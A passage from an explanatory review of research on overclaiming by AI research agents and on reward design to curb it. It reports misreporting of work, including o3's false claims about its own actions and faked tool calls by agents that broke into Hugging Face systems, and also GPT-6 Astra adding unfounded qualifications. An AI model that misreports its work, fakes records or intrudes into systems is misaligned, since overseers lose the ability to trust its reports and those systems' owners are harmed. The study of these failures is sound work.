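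In the invented example, the finding "A scored higher than B on three datasets" could not support the claim "A outperforms B on text classification", so the system would have to write a narrower claim. If the fault is in an earlier step, such as an experiment that doesn't test the hypothesis, the system repairs that step and rebuilds the findings and claims that depend on it. An unfavourable result stays in the graph and can lead to a negative claim.

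Ren and colleagues compared EviGraph with two other research systems, using the same language model in all three. They measured how many reported values matched the execution records and how many of the paper's claims the records supported.

| System | Values that match the records (%) | Claims that the records support (%) |
|---|---|---|
| NanoResearch | 96.15 | 14.4 |
| EviGraph | 87.73 | 37.85 |
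| AutoResearchClaw | 53 | 27 |

NanoResearch had the most accurate numbers but the lowest share of supported claims. This is evidence that AI-written papers can report accurate numbers and still make unsupported claims, and that checking only the numbers would have misranked the systems on how well their claims were supported.

The percentages in the last column are probably too low, because the language model that extracted the claims included statements about earlier work and the importance of the problem, which the records of a run can hardly support. Ren and colleagues call the measure conservative. They don't report comparing the language model's judgements with those of people.

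EviGraph writes a paper only after its inspector has approved the evidence for every claim it keeps, yet a separate judge accepted just 38% of the claims in the finished papers. The background statements may explain much of the gap. Some of it may also come from claims the system added while turning the graph into prose, or from an inspector that was too lenient. The published figures don't show how much each contributed, and the researchers did not test the inspector on its own.

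### Correcting an agent while it works

An audit of a finished run can document an overclaim but not prevent it, so Siow and colleagues built a second version of RIDAR that follows an agent as it works. A single Analyzer reads the trajectory as it grows, and a program passes the Analyzer's findings to the agent at the next opportunity. When the agent tries to finish, the program keeps the session open until the Analyzer has compared the final report with the whole record. The agent can then correct the report, and the Analyzer reviews the corrected version.

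The researchers reran 20 tasks under three combinations of model and software, and paired each of the 60 new runs with an earlier one that had received no feedback. The average number of violations left at the end of a run fell from 14.9 to 9.4, or by 36.8%. False or misused citations and misdescribed work accounted for 198 of the total drop of 328. The researchers don't give a separate figure for contribution inflation, so the improvement may have been smaller for overclaims of scope and certainty.

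It is also unclear how much of the improvement an independent expert would see. GLM-5.3 was the Analyzer for both the feedback and the final scoring, with the same 22 questions, so agents corrected the problems GLM-5.3 detects and GLM-5.3 then helped count what was left. The scoring also used GPT-5.6 Sol as the Verifier, which offers some protection against feedback and scoring missing the same problems. Expert labels for even a sample of the 60 pairs would be better evidence.

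In eight of the pairs, the run with feedback ended with more violations than the run without it. The researchers traced 85% of the remaining violations in those eight runs with feedback to problems that the live Analyzer had missed. Only 4.5% remained because an agent received feedback but did not fully fix the problem. Agents seem willing to correct overclaims when someone points them out, so noticing them in time is the harder part.

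A simpler approach is to remind agents not to overclaim. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, do this in Station, a simulated research community in which six agents run experiments and publish papers for one another. Every 50 rounds, each established agent has to review its recent work as an outside expert would, following a prompt drawn at random from a pool. Under one of these prompts, headed "Overclaiming", the agent has to consider whether it has read too much into its results, for example by dismissing an entire class of methods after one specific run.

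The example shows that agents can overstate failure too. "Memory modules do not help", based on one poorly tuned module, is too broad in the same way as "A outperforms B on text classification". In a community like Station, such a claim could also discourage other agents from trying again.

Du and Chung didn't measure whether the prompt reduces overclaiming. They measured what share of a published paper's findings the agents rediscovered. That share fell from 75.8% to 57.9% when they removed all the reflection prompts and a supervising agent that keeps the others from changing direction too soon. Because they removed these together, the result can't isolate the effect of any one prompt.

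### Caution that adds nothing

An agent can reduce its violation count by supporting its claims better, but also by deleting claims or making them vague. Siow and colleagues don't report whether the corrected papers told readers as much as the uncorrected ones. There is evidence that some models retreat from claims too readily when asked to be careful.

In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to each revise 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers published before ChatGPT, so that the paragraphs would hold up under peer review. In paragraphs that analysed results, the original text had about one qualification per 2,500 words that had no basis in the paragraph itself. GPT-6 Astra wrote one per 77 words. Across all the paragraphs, it retracted 7.9% of the original claims and weakened or narrowed another 38%. Other models almost never retracted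 a claim, and Claude and DeepSeek models added hardly any unfounded qualifications.

The models saw only one paragraph of each paper, so a qualification with no basis in that paragraph could still be justified by the rest of the paper. Two PhD students therefore compared GPT-6 Astra's versions with the full papers. They found that most retractions corrected real overstatements, but most added qualifications gave a careful reader no new information.

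The number of unfounded qualifications that models added depended heavily on the wording of the request. They added almost none when Liao and colleagues asked them only to polish the text, and the most when told to address a reviewer's likely concerns. GPT-6 Astra added fewer when asked to state each claim as strongly as the evidence warrants than when asked to make the paragraph scientifically accurate, but still far more than when asked only to polish it.

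Asking a model to polish a paragraph can also lead it to overstate the evidence. *Paper Pilot* (2026) reports a preliminary test in which two models were asked to make accurate, suitably hedged paragraphs more polished and compelling for a leading journal. All 45 revisions went beyond the evidence, for instance by adding superlatives or removing hedges. Rules that tied the revision to the evidence reduced the problem, but both models still removed some hedges. The paragraphs were synthetic and one of the models, GPT-4o mini, is old, so the test is better evidence that this can happen than of how often it does.

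Automated reviewers could make unnecessary caution worse. Liao and colleagues found that AI reviewers gave higher scores to revisions that addressed a reviewer's concerns, and that the scores fell when only the qualifications were removed. People in a small study found the same revisions harder to read. Macharla Vasu and colleagues had found that models gave lower scores to cautious rewrites. The two results may be compatible, because Macharla Vasu's rewrites softened the language throughout, while Liao's revisions answered specific objections.

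### What a reward would have to measure

Developers often train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to produce outputs that earn a high numerical reward. A model rewarded only for getting a low overstatement score from James and colleagues' overclaim detector, RIGOURATE, could learn to write empty sentences. RIGOURATE's score measures whether a claim is proportionate to its evidence, and a claim that says almost nothing needs almost no evidence.

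The invented figures below illustrate the problem. Suppose a checker deducts 10 points for each claim it rejects, and each supported claim has some value to readers. "Penalty only" is the average reward from deductions alone. The last column adds the value of the claims the checker accepts.

| Claim | Chance that the checker accepts it | Value to readers | Penalty only | Value and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
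| "A outperforms B on text classification." | 30% | 10 | −7.0 | −4.0 |
| "A scored higher than B on Reviews, News and Questions." | 99% | 3 | −0.1 | 2.9 |
| "A and B may differ in some settings." | 100% | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The careful claim scores highest only when the reward includes both the value and the penalty. With the penalty alone, the vague sentence scores highest, and with the value alone, the broad claim does, at 3.0 points to 2.97.

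One way to discourage vagueness is to penalize it, as *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) does for a model that writes image captions. Without a penalty, the model could hedge everything to get a good score from the judge that checks its claims. The method allows a set number of hedges and multiplies the reward by e<sup>−0.1</sup>, or about 0.905, for each additional one. Five excess hedges reduce the reward to about 61% of its original value.

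Applying this rule to research papers would be risky, because a paper with weak evidence may need many hedges. The rule would also miss empty sentences that contain no hedge, such as "We compared two classifiers."

A paper without claims would satisfy EviGraph's condition that every claim has support, so Ren and colleagues also require at least one claim and coverage of the results that the task asked for. A reward could extend this idea by depending partly on how many questions a reader could answer correctly from the paper alone. Before the agent starts writing the paper, a separate system would use the trajectory to draw up questions that the paper ought to answer, such as which classifier won on each dataset and which experiments failed. The vague sentence about A and B would answer none of them, and the agent would lose points for leaving out the fourth dataset.

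The checker would also need access to the agent's trajectory. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward agents for appearing to finish a task when the grader can't tell whether they did the work, although they did not test this. They cite OpenAI's explanation that o3 made false claims about its own actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI reported reducing the problem by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. In OverclaimBench, 93.6% of the incomplete reviews by three later models, all GPT-5.6, were still misleading.

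Agents also have a reason to falsify the trajectory if their reward depends on it. Smyth and colleagues cite an incident, investigated by the AI evaluation organization METR, in which OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Some of the agents expected the scorer to inspect their records, and at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls. A checker should therefore rely on logs that the agent cannot edit.

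No published experiment appears to have trained a research-writing model to lower an overclaim score and measured whether its papers became less informative. Such an experiment would need to measure the overclaim rate and something like how many questions about the results readers could answer. People, or a model that had played no part in the training, would have to judge both.
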